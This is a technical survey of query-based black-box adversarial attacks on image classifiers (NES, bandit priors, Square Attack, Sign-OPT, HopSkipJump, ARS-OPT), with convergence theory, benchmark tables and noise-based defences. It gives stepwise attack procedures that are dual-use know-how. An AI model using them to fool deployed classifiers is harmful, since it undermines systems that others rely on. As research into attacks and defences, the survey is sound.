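This error term is far too large to show that the two estimates are equivalent. On average, n random directions capture a fraction n/d of the gradient's squared length, so both inner products are about (n/d)·‖b‖². For d = 300,000 and n = 100, that is 0.00033·‖b‖², but the paper's error term is 1.25·‖b‖². The difference can never exceed ‖b‖² anyway, because the inner product with a projection is at most ‖b‖² and the inner product with the NES estimate is never negative. For n = 10, the error term is 0.5·‖b‖², about 15,000 times the inner product. The same bound would almost certainly hold if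 the NES estimate were replaced with the zero vector.

The two estimates are nevertheless close, as a small change to the proof shows. The proof bounds a sum of n squared slopes by d times a bound on the largest one, but n times that bound is enough. Replacing d with n reduces the error term to order (n/d)^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. This is about √(n/d) times the inner product, or 0.018 times for n = 100.

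Even the corrected theorem applies only to estimating a single gradient from scratch. It doesn't limit an attack that reuses earlier measurements, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry attribute their improvement over NES to this reuse.

### What static regret would guarantee

The appendices of *Prior Convictions* prove the least-squares results but contain no regret theorem for the attack. The standard theorems do not cover the loss f_t, because dividing by ‖g‖ makes it non-convex. With a gradient of (1, 0), for example, f_t is 0.707 at (−1, 1) and 0.949 at (−3, 1). At the midpoint, (−2, 1), it is 0.894, which is above the average of those two values, 0.828.

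The update drops the division and uses −⟨b_t, g⟩, which is linear and therefore convex. But under the ℓ2 norm the attack does not bound v, and a linear loss over an unbounded set has no minimum to measure regret against. Limiting the guesses to the unit ball ensures a minimum exists and still allows every direction. The two-point regret bound is then of order L√(dT), where L is now the maximum length of the gradients b_t.

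This bound is too weak to be useful within the 10,000-query cap. A learner that always guesses zero has regret of at most LT, and the bound improves on this only when T is larger than d, ignoring constants. The cap allows 5,000 rounds, but d is about 7,450 even with tiling.

Static regret also compares the learner with a single fixed direction, and the gradient may turn too much for any one direction to stay useful. At 26 degrees per step, the gradient can reverse within seven steps. If it pointed one way for the first half of an attack and the opposite way for the second, every fixed direction would have a total inner product with it near zero. A learner could then do as well as the best fixed direction even if its guesses were useless throughout.

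### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a changing sequence of points u_1, …, u_T instead of a single point. For an attack, the natural choice for u_t is the true gradient direction in round t. If J is smooth with constant β and each image step is h times a guess g_t in the unit ball, then

J(x_T) − J(x_0) ≥ h·[⟨b_1, g_1⟩ + … + ⟨b_T, g_T⟩] − βh²T/2,

as long as the image does not reach the edge of the permitted set. The sum of inner products equals the sum of the gradient lengths minus the dynamic regret. Low dynamic regret therefore guarantees progress even though J is not convex, which static regret does not.

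The bounds depend on how far the comparison points u_t move, measured by the path length P_T, the sum of the distances ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖. With two-point feedback, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved a bound of order √(T(1 + P_T)) in *Bandit Convex Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, and no algorithm can improve on its dependence on T and P_T. With one-point feedback, they proved a bound of order T^(3/4)·(1 + P_T)^(1/4) if the learner knows P_T in advance and T^(3/4)·(1 + P_T)^(1/2) if it does not.

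The proof follows the earlier argument for gradient descent, in which each round with large regret brings the learner closer to the comparison point. When that point moves, it can undo some of this progress, and the total progress lost is proportional to P_T. The step size should therefore be larger when the comparison point moves faster. Since the learner does not know P_T, Zhao and colleagues run many copies of the algorithm with different step sizes and give more weight to those that do well. All the copies share one gradient estimate, so this takes no extra queries.

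Their two-point bound also contains a factor of d. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) reduces this factor to √d by using the average squared length of the gradient estimate instead of its maximum, as Shamir did for static regret.

Dynamic regret suits the attack better than static regret, but the bound still guarantees nothing for gradients that turn as fast as those measured. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, so the path length is about 0.45T, which makes √(dT(1 + P_T)) many times larger than T. The bound falls below T only if the gradient direction moves by less than 1/d per round on average, or 0.00013 with tiling. An attacker can slow the turning by taking smaller image steps, but each step then raises J by less. The bound holds for every comparison sequence, including directions that follow the gradient loosely and move less, but these would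 also have to move by less than 1/d per round on average.

### Regret with predicted gradients

The time prior amounts to a prediction that the next gradient will resemble the last one. In *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity*, Wang, Barik and Tan (2026) asked whether good predictions can reduce a learner's regret. Before each round, the learner receives a prediction m_t of the gradient, and S_T is the sum of the squared prediction errors.

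When the learner sees only one value per round, good predictions do not guarantee low regret. Wang, Barik and Tan prove a lower bound of (3/16)·σ√T using a linear loss whose slope has unknown sign and size σ/(2D√T), where D is the diameter of the set. Each round adds a random offset of standard deviation σ to the loss. Predicting zero every time gives S_T = σ²/(4D²), which does not grow with T. But the learner needs the sign of the slope to find the minimum, and the offsets hide it for all T rounds.

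With two values per round, the offset cancels. Wang and colleagues then use the prediction as a baseline and measure only the error in it:

ĝ = m + (d/2δ)·[f(x + δu) − f(x − δu) − 2δ⟨m, u⟩]·u,

where u is a random unit vector. In the earlier example of f(x, y) = x² + y² at (1, 0), the gradient is (2, 0), and the ordinary two-point estimate ranges from the zero vector to (4, 0). A prediction of (1.8, 0) leaves an error of only 0.2, and the estimates then range from (1.8, 0) to (2.2, 0).

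For smooth convex losses, this gives regret of order D√(d·E[S_T]). They prove that no learner can do better than order D√S_T, even one that sees the whole loss function, so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of √d. Their method needs smoothness. To show this, they construct a loss with a bend so close to the queried point that the measured slope differs from the gradient by L/3, however small δ is.

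The result extends to dynamic regret, with a bound of order √(d·S_T·(D² + D·P_T)). Yu and colleagues also prove dynamic regret bounds for two-point feedback, but their bounds depend on the variation of the gradient instead of the prediction error.

Bandits-TD does not subtract its prediction in this way. When J is nearly linear, its update Δ is the same whatever v is, so the noise in each update depends on the length of the whole gradient, not on the error in v. However, subtracting the prediction would help little at the accuracy the attack reaches. For gradients of length 1, if the attacker knew the previous gradient exactly and its cosine with the current one were 0.9, the squared error would be 0.2 per round, which would multiply the regret bound by √0.2, or 0.45. With a cosine of 0.25, the value calculated above for 500 pairs and tiling, even the best scaling of the prediction leaves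 a squared error of 0.94, which lowers the bound by only 3%.

### How much a prior direction is worth

Cheng and colleagues do not use regret and instead ask how much the loss falls per step. If a step follows an estimated direction with the best step size for a β-smooth function f, the expected fall is at least

C·‖∇f‖²/(2β),

where C is the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. Measuring slopes along q random directions gives C = q/d. Measuring one more slope, along a prior direction whose squared cosine with the gradient is D, gives

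C = D + (1 − D)·q/(d − 1).

Here D is a number between 0 and 1, not the diameter it denoted earlier. Each random direction adds about 1/d to C, so the prior adds as much as about D·d random directions. For Inception v3, a prior direction with a cosine of only 0.1 adds as much as about 2,700 random directions. A useless prior wastes one query per step but does no other harm.

For a smooth convex function, they prove that the simple regret after T steps is at most 2βR²/(C(T + 1)), where C is now a lower bound on the expected squared cosine and R is the greatest distance from the minimum to any point whose loss is no higher than at the start. They leave non-convex functions to future work, but their bound on the decrease per step does not use convexity. The average squared gradient norm over N steps is therefore at most 2βΔ/(CN), with the same C, where Δ is again the starting loss minus the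 minimum loss. For one random direction, C is 1/d, which gives the earlier bound of 2dβΔ/N.

An attack can also use the direction of its previous step as the prior. Cheng and colleagues show that, with step size η, this prior's squared cosine is at least (1 − βη)² times that of the previous estimate. At the best step size, η = 1/β, this lower bound is zero, because a full step can remove all the slope along the direction it follows.

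With smaller steps, the direction stays useful and accuracy builds up over time. At a tenth of the best step size, C settles at about 5.3 times q/d, but a step that short makes 5.3 times less progress for the same C. The two effects cancel, so the method makes about the same progress per step as random directions with the best step size. In this theory, the time prior mainly compensates for a step size that is too small. It can speed up the search further when the function is smoother in some regions than in others, because a fixed step size is too small for the smoother regions.

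Their method adds the prior direction to random directions from the whole space, whereas tiling restricts the search to a subspace that may not contain the minimum.

In targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images, random directions alone required a median of 777 queries at a step size of 0.2 and 1,596 at 0.1. With the previous direction as a prior, the medians were 484 at 0.2, 572 at 0.1 and 704 at 0.05. Halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly doubled the median for random directions but raised it by only 18% with the prior, as the theory suggests. The reported results include no step size above 0.2, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap between 777 and 484 queries.

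## Attacks that use one bit per query

Bandits-TD uses both the size and the sign of the difference between two scores. Square Attack, which needs far fewer queries, uses only the sign, so it gets one bit from each query. An attacker who sees only labels also gets one bit, and has to choose queries for which that bit is informative. By 2012, theorists had shown that one bit per query can be enough to minimise some convex functions efficiently.

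### Minimising a function from comparisons

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied a learner who never sees a function value. The learner submits two points, x and y, and finds out which has the lower value. The answer may be wrong, but it is right with probability at least

1/2 + min{c, μ·|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1)},

where c and μ are positive constants. If κ = 1, the guaranteed reliability is the same for every pair of points, and error-free answers are a special case. If κ = 2, the answer gets closer to a coin toss as the two values get closer. This is what happens when the learner compares two values with Gaussian noise.

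Their bounds apply to functions that are smooth and strongly convex. The table converts them into query counts for accuracy ε, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The upper bounds also assume the search is unconstrained.

| What a query returns | Queries that any method needs | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, κ = 1 | d·log(1/ε) | d·log²(1/ε) |
| Comparison, κ = 2 | d/ε² | d³/ε² |
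| One value with Gaussian noise | d/ε² | d³/ε² |

The algorithm behind the upper bounds picks a coordinate at random, searches for the lowest point along it, moves there and repeats. The search only needs to compare function values. For example, if f(u) = (u − 0.3)² on the interval from 0 to 1, the value at 0.25 is lower than the value at 0.5, so the minimum must be to the left of 0.5. If neither 0.25 nor 0.75 had a lower value than 0.5, the minimum would be between 0.25 and 0.75. In every case two comparisons halve the interval, and twenty shrink it to less than a thousandth of its length.

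Without errors, the number of line searches and the length of each search both grow as log(1/ε), so the bound in the table contains the square of that logarithm. The lower bound holds because locating a point to k binary digits in each of d coordinates takes d·k bits, and each comparison supplies at most one.

If answers can be wrong, the learner repeats each comparison until the result is reliable. For κ = 2, the line searches must detect differences of about ε/d, so each comparison takes about (d/ε)² repeats, for a total of d³/ε². The learner would repeat forever if two points had exactly equal values, so the algorithm uses more than two points on the line. This works because a strongly convex function cannot take nearly the same value at three equally spaced points.

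The number of queries depends on ε in the same way for comparisons and noisy values. Close to the minimum, the noise is much larger than the differences between values, so a noisy value contains little information beyond its sign. Shamir's lower bound of d²/ε² queries for smooth and strongly convex functions is stronger than the one in the table. It should apply to noisy comparisons too, because a comparison of two noisy values cannot contain more information than the values themselves. That leaves a factor of d between the upper and lower bounds for comparisons.

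An attacker who compares the scores of a deterministic classifier gets error-free answers. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the query count for error-free comparisons, d·log²(1/ε), is about 210, while the count with noise, d³/ε², is ten million. These counts apply only to convex functions, but they suggest that noise increases the number of queries a learner needs much more than seeing only comparisons does.

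### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko and colleagues based Square Attack on random search, a method from 1963 that makes random changes and keeps those that lower the loss. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, each colour channel moves up or down by the full budget ρ, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel.
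3. Inside the square, set each pixel value to ρ above or below its original value, according to the channel's sign.
4. Query the new image. Keep the change if the margin loss is lower than before, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier makes a mistake.

Each square covers 5% of the image at first, and a fixed schedule halves this area eight times over 10,000 queries. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3. The attack keeps nearly every pixel value at the edge of its permitted range throughout, because Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ attacks usually end there. NES, by contrast, moves towards the edge in small steps.

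An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the attack picks two windows, erases the change in one, and uses the freed budget to make a larger change in the other.

The attack uses only the sign of a change in score to decide which changes to keep. A defence that alters scores can therefore mislead it only by reversing that sign. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

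### The convergence result and its assumptions

Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search finds a point with a small gradient if the loss is β-smooth and the search is unconstrained. Let s be the random change in one step and γ a number that sets its size. The changes must average to zero and satisfy two conditions for every vector v:

average of ‖s‖² ≤ Aγ² and average of |⟨s, v⟩| ≥ Bγ‖v‖.

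The second condition ensures that the changes overlap with the gradient wherever it points. Half of the overlapping changes go downhill, and the acceptance rule keeps those that lower the loss. With γ/√T in place of γ, where T is the number of steps, the smallest expected gradient norm along the way is at most

(2/(γB√T))·(Δ + Aβγ²/2),

where Δ is again the starting loss minus the minimum loss.

Square Attack's changes do not satisfy the second condition. All values in a square's colour channel move together, so if the gradient alternates in sign like a chessboard, its entries cancel within every square with an even side. The condition holds for a variant that draws a separate sign for each pixel value.

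Even for this variant, the theorem does not explain why the attack is fast. With the variant's constants and the best γ, the squared gradient norm is at most 16(d/k)·dβΔ/T, where k is the number of values that each step changes. The earlier bound for two-point estimates is 4dβΔ/T, counting two queries per step. If each step changes 5% of the image, the bound for random search is 80 times larger than the two-point bound.

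The argument for squares is based on how convolutional image classifiers work. The first layer applies small filters to every patch of the image, and a change can affect a filter's output most if it covers the whole patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given area, the shapes closest to a square contain the most such patches. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2 × 18 rectangle contains none. This argument concerns only the largest possible effect on the first layer, so it makes squares a plausible choice but does not prove that they lower the loss faster.

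### Square Attack on ImageNet

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the results for Inception v3, with ρ = 0.05 under the ℓ∞ norm and ρ = 5 under the ℓ2 norm. SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient on a grid that it gradually refines, and SimBA-DCT tries steps along a fixed set of perpendicular directions. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

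| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Median queries, successes | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Bandits | 3.4% | 218 | 957 | 1,264 |
| ℓ∞ | SignHunter | 1.0% | 95 | 471 | 566 |
| ℓ∞ | Square Attack | 0.3% | 24 | 197 | 226 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits | 9.8% | 660 | 1,486 | 2,320 |
| ℓ2 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 564 | 651 | 3,970 |
| ℓ2 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 385 | 1,100 | 1,732 |

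With failures included, the bandit attack used 5.6 times as many queries as Square Attack under the ℓ∞ norm, but only 1.3 times as many under the ℓ2 norm. On VGG16, Square Attack's median under the ℓ∞ norm was one query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of its successful attacks.

A second test measured the effect of each design choice separately. It used ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, whose inputs have 150,528 values. Every version had a success rate that rounded to 100%.

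| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into squares reduced the mean number of queries from 401 to 153, and using a single sign for each colour channel in a square reduced it to 73. The convergence argument applies to the version with separate signs within a square, which took about twice as many queries as the final attack.

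The version in the first row uses no image structure beyond the limits on pixel values, but it compares well with the bandit attack on the same network. The bandit attack took a mean of 727 queries and failed on 1.4% of images. The medians were almost equal, at 132 and 136 queries. So discarding the size of the score differences did not put random search at a disadvantage on this network, perhaps because random search makes changes of the largest permitted size from the start.

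### From labels to a distance

Random search does not work directly with labels, because most changes to a correctly classified image leave the label as it was. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, solved this by searching over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified image along θ.

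The attack looks for the direction θ with the smallest g(θ). g usually changes gradually with θ, even though the label jumps from one class to another. If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance D, then g(θ) is D divided by the cosine of the angle between θ and the shortest route to the boundary. For a random direction in 150,528 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/388, so g(θ) is hundreds of times D.

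To evaluate g, the attacker starts at the distance found for the previous direction and moves outwards or inwards in steps of 1% until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. The rest is an ordinary zeroth-order method that uses these values of g, which Cheng, Le and colleagues call the OPT attack. At each iteration, it averages one-sided difference estimates over 20 random directions.

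If g is smooth, their theorem guarantees an average squared gradient norm of at most ε after about d/ε iterations, the same order as with exact values of g. The proof allows an error in g of order ε^(3/2)/d. Ignoring constants, reaching that precision for ResNet-50 with ε = 0.01 takes about 27 halvings, each using one query.

The theorems for convex functions do not apply, because g has the same value at θ and at 2θ, and a convex function with this property must be constant.

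On ResNet-50, the OPT attack reached an average ℓ2 distance of 3.11 after 237,342 queries. Spread evenly over the image, this would change each pixel value by about 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Boundary Attack, an earlier method that takes a random walk along the decision boundary, reached 3.77 after 260,797 queries. Cheng, Le and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradients for a white-box attack to follow.

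### Sign-OPT's single query

Most of these queries measure g precisely in directions that the attack uses only to estimate a slope. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Sign-OPT* that one query is enough to tell whether g rises or falls. Suppose the boundary is at distance 5 along θ. The attacker tilts the direction to θ + hu, where h is small and u is random, and queries the image at distance 5 in the new direction. If the classifier gets this image wrong, the boundary is nearer in that direction and g has fallen, whereas if the label is still correct, g has risen. Each label therefore gives the attacker a comparison between two values of g, like those that Jamieson and colleagues studied.

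At each step, Sign-OPT tests Q = 200 random directions, multiplies each by its observed sign, and adds up the results. It moves θ in the direction opposite to this sum, then measures g once at the new θ.

Keeping only the signs costs surprisingly little. Suppose the attacker tests q perpendicular random directions. With exact slopes, the best combination has an average squared cosine of q/d with the gradient. With signs only, the average is

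(1 + (2/π)(q − 1))/d,

as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. The factor 2/π appears because slopes along random directions are close to normally distributed, and the squared average size of a standard normal number is 2/π. The signs therefore keep about 64% of the squared cosine. If an exact slope takes 27 queries and a sign takes one, estimates of equal accuracy should be about 17 times cheaper. Cheng, Singh and colleagues measured savings of 5 to 10 times for the whole attack, which also spends queries on choosing step sizes and measuring g.

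Their own convergence theorem is much weaker. It assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient is bounded, and that the noise in the gradient estimate is symmetric with a single peak. It then bounds the expected gradient norm after T steps by a constant times

√(d/T) + d/√Q.

The second term does not shrink with more steps, and for ResNet-50 with Q = 200 it is about 10,600. Reducing it to 1 would take about 23 billion queries per step, although d + 1 values of g are enough to estimate the full gradient. The squared-cosine formula has no such limit, because even one sign per step gives some progress on average if the steps are small enough.

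The tests on ResNet-50 used 100 images. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance at three budgets and, in brackets, the share of images with a distance below 3. Guessing Smart is a version of Boundary Attack that favours smooth, low-frequency changes.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 (0%) | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
| OPT attack | 83.85 (2%) | 16.77 (14%) | 4.27 (34%) |
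| Guessing Smart | 16.69 (12%) | 13.27 (12%) | 12.88 (12%) |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 (8%) | 2.99 (50%) | 1.21 (90%) |

A white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner found changes that averaged 1.51 in size on the same network. With enough queries, Sign-OPT found slightly smaller ones using only labels.

### HopSkipJump's estimate at the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the gradient of the classifier's scores instead of the gradient of g. Each iteration starts from a misclassified image:

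1. Move towards the original image by repeated halving until the current image x is almost on the boundary.
2. Query B images x + δu_b, where the u_b are random unit vectors. Let φ_b be 1 if the classifier gets the image wrong and −1 if it gets it right.
3. Average the vectors φ_b·u_b to estimate the direction in which the wrong class gains most.
4. Step along this estimate, shortening the step until the resulting image is still misclassified, and return to step 1.

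The estimate in step 3 has the form of a one-point estimate with labels in place of values, but it avoids the usual problem with small radii. The margin is known to be zero on the boundary, so each label gives the sign of a difference from a known value. The attack uses only the estimate's direction, so it never divides by δ. Cheng, Singh and colleagues nevertheless attribute the differences between the two attacks to the higher variance of one-point estimates, but for small probes near a flat boundary, both attacks get almost the same signs. In the researchers' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two attacks used similar numbers of queries, although Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change.

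If the boundary is curved, a probe that runs nearly parallel to it can land on the wrong side. Let S be the margin loss with its sign reversed, and let β be its smoothness constant. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9β²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²).

To keep this bound from getting worse in high dimensions, the attack sets δ to the current distance from the original image divided by d. A typical probe then moves about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, and the image x must be much closer to the boundary than that. Getting x this close takes about 26 halvings for ResNet-50. Because x is never exactly on the boundary, the attack also subtracts the average label from each φ_b, which reduces the variance when most probes land on the same side.

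The d² factor in the bound is probably larger than necessary. Curvature can reverse a label only if the probe's component along the gradient is below βδ/(2‖∇S‖), and the vectors from these probes point in many directions and partly cancel. Allowing for this gives a loss in the cosine of order β²δ²d/‖∇S‖², so a radius proportional to 1/√d would control the bias.

The difference matters because the published radius is very small. At a distance of 10 on ResNet-50, δ is 0.000066, and a typical pixel value changes by less than 0.0000002. Pixel values in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so if a classifier accepts only 8-bit images, rounding would remove nearly all of these changes.

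In tests on 100 ImageNet images, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance for untargeted attacks was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. After 20,000 queries, Boundary Attack's median was 2.71 and the OPT attack's was 5.26. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJump's median was 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

These results also give a rough idea of how many more queries an attacker needs when a model returns only labels. Under the ℓ∞ norm, HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 0.057 after 1,000 queries to 0.017 after 5,000, so it came within the budget of 0.05 at some point between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Square Attack, which sees the scores, needed a median of 11 queries for that budget on a network of the same design. The median with only labels was therefore at least 90 times as high. Under the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 5, it was at least 6 times as high.

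### Momentum and surrogate models

ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, uses the same signs as Sign-OPT but in an adaptation of Nesterov's accelerated random search. It maintains two directions, the current direction θ and a second direction m that accumulates past gradient estimates. At each step, it estimates the gradient at a weighted average of the two, then updates both.

The acceleration requires an unbiased gradient estimate, but a sum of signed directions is biased. Xu and colleagues therefore use two precise values of g to measure its slope along that sum. The slope times that direction equals, on average, the true gradient times the value of the squared-cosine formula above, so dividing by that value removes the bias.

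Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between g and its minimum shrinks as 1/T² after T steps, under what they call standard assumptions. The original accelerated method relies on convexity for such a guarantee, and g cannot be convex unless it is constant. The constants in the bound are also large. With 200 signs per step on ResNet-50, the squared cosine is about 1/1,180, so the bound becomes useful only after roughly 1,180 steps, or 236,000 queries for the signs alone. The theorem therefore cannot account for gains at smaller budgets. In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks.

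A second version, PARS-OPT, also measures the slope along gradients from surrogate models, used as gradient priors. Park, Miller and McLaughlin had already used a surrogate to guide a label-only attack in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024). They report about five times the success rate of the methods they compared it with, especially at budgets as small as 100 and 250 queries. Both approaches depend on a surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's.

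### Design choices from theorems and from images

Theory had the most direct influence on HopSkipJump. Its probe radius and the precision of its boundary search follow from the bias bound, and a variance theorem supports subtracting the average label. Its step-size rule comes from a convergence theorem that assumes exact gradients and covers step sizes proportional to t^(−q) for 1/2 < q < 1. The attack uses q = 1/2, just outside that range.

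Sign-OPT's main idea came from the geometry of g, and the convergence theorem did not determine its settings. Cheng, Singh and colleagues chose Q = 200 by tuning on a small set of examples, although their bound would require Q to be in the billions. Neither Sign-OPT nor HopSkipJump assumes that the input is an image.

Square Attack takes its acceptance rule from an old optimisation method. Its use of squares, uniform colours and stripes is based on observations about images and convolutional networks. Together, these three choices reduced the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 from 393 to 73. The convergence theorem applies to a slower variant of the attack.

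In a test on ResNet-50, Guessing Smart's use of image structure, a bias towards smooth changes, helped most when queries were scarce. After 4,000 queries, its average distance from the original images was 16.69, compared with 23.19 for Sign-OPT, which estimates the gradient from signs. After 160,000 queries, Guessing Smart's average distance had fallen only to 12.88, while Sign-OPT's had fallen to 1.21.

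## Defences that degrade the attacker's gradient estimate

When an attacker queries a fixed, deterministic classifier with two almost identical images, any difference in its answers comes from the difference between the images. A provider can remove this advantage by adding random noise to each answer, or by returning altered scores that mislead the search. Neither method retrains the classifier, so most of its adversarial examples remain and are only harder to find.

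### Noise in the two-point estimate

Suppose the provider adds independent random numbers e₁ and e₂, each with mean zero and variance σ², to the two values in a pair. The two-point estimate becomes

g = (d/2δ)·(f(x + δu) − f(x − δu) + e₁ − e₂)·u.

The noise leaves the average of g unchanged but makes g longer. Since u has length 1 and e₁ − e₂ has variance 2σ², the noise adds

(d/2δ)²·2σ² = d²σ²/(2δ²)

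to the average squared length. Unlike the difference between the true values, the noise does not shrink with δ, so dividing by δ amplifies it.

Averaging the estimates from m pairs, each with a new direction and new noise, divides the noise term by m and takes 2m queries. The table uses d = 10, σ = 0.01 and a linear loss with a gradient of length 1. The last two columns show the averaging needed to reduce the noise term to 10, which is the average squared length of one estimate without noise.

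| Radius δ | Noise term, one pair | Pairs needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Once the noise dominates, a radius ten times smaller requires 100 times as many queries. A larger radius increases the smoothing bias, so the attacker faces the same trade-off as with one-point feedback. In the regret bound, the noise contributes Rdσ√T/(√2·δ), which is the one-point term RdC√T/δ with σ/√2 in place of C. Balancing this term against the smoothing bias again gives regret of order T^(3/4), but the constant is about 12 times smaller when σ = 0.01 and C = 1.

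### Random noise on the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add noise to the image instead of the score. The provider answers a query for x with the classifier's output at x + νv, where ν sets the noise level and v is a new standard normal vector for each query. If the loss f is nearly linear around x, the noise changes the loss by about ν⟨∇f(x), v⟩, which has standard deviation ν‖∇f(x)‖. The noise in the score is therefore largest where the loss is steepest.

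Suppose the defender adds independent random noise of size ν to the input of each query. An attack like NES, which estimates the gradient from opposite pairs of Gaussian probes of size μ, then needs about 1 + ν²/(2μ²) times as many pairs to get an equally accurate estimate, whatever the length of the gradient. With ν = 0.02, that is about 201 times as many pairs for μ = 0.001 and three times as many for μ = 0.01.

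An obvious response for the attacker is therefore to use larger probes. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) claimed in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even small noise neutralises most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues object that this ignores attackers who enlarge their probes. In their CIFAR-10 tests, NES almost never failed when the noise scale ν and the probe size μ were both 0.01. But probes that are too large also hurt the attack. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

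They then tuned each attack's probe size and amount of averaging and tested it on ResNet-50 with ν = 0.02. The noise reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 74.9% to 73.0%. In the table, each arrow goes from the undefended classifier's value to the defended classifier's, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 |
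|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% → 24.5% | 1,032 → 3,042 | 1,032 → 4,746 |
| Bandits | 2% → 53.6% | 329 → 391 | 523 → 5,541 |
| SignHunter | 3% → 31.4% | 264 → 661 | 556 → 3,593 |
| Square Attack | 0% → 10.1% | 77 → 82 | 77 → 1,083 |

With failures included, Square Attack's cost rose 14-fold, but it still succeeded on about 90% of images.

Fine-tuning the classifier on noisy images lets the provider use more noise. With ν = 0.05, accuracy was 71.2%, and Square Attack failed on 14.6% of images.

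### What averaging recovers

An attacker can also submit the same image several times and average the answers, which makes Square Attack less likely to misjudge whether a change lowers the loss. If a change lowers the loss by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, Gaussian noise reverses the sign of the measured difference 16% of the time. Averaging ten answers per image reduces this to 0.08%. In an ImageNet test by Qin and colleagues, with ν = 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%.

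NES did slightly worse with averaging under the same limit, failing on 78.1% of images instead of 76.2%. It already averages over directions, and measuring a new direction reduces both the noise and the error from measuring too few directions, while repeating an old one reduces only the noise. The test also used probes of 0.001, which are far too small for this noise level. With tuned settings on ResNet-50, NES failed on only 24.5% of images.

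Their theorem on averaging has one term that shrinks as the attacker averages more answers and another, proportional to ν⁴d³/μ², that does not. This does not justify their conclusion that averaging has a limited effect. With unlimited averaging, the attacker sees exact values of the loss smoothed by the input noise. This smoothed loss has the same Lipschitz constant as the original, so the limit on the length of the gradient estimate is the same as without a defence, whatever the ratio ν/μ. The second term probably arises because the proof bounds the curvature errors of the two loss values separately, although these errors largely cancel when one value is subtracted from the other.

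Another of their theorems shows that noise reverses the sign of a change h in the loss with probability at most 2Lν√d/|h|. Because this is an upper bound, it cannot show that the defence misleads the attacker often. For Inception v3 with L = 1 and ν = 0.02, the bound is above 1 unless the loss changes by more than 20, but a loss that is a difference of probabilities can change by at most 2.

### Random logit scaling

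*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m, drawn anew for each query. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the defence does not reduce accuracy. But the scaling raises the ratio of any two class probabilities to the power m. If a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the true margin of 0.2 is reported as 0.10 when m = 0.5 and as 0.97 when m = 10.

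Their main ImageNet test used ResNet-50, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% (1,406) | 99.6% (428) | 100% (74) |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 points | 83.8% (2,998) | 53.3% (580) | 75.5% (179) |
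| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% (2,572) | 54.2% (433) | 59.6% (188) |
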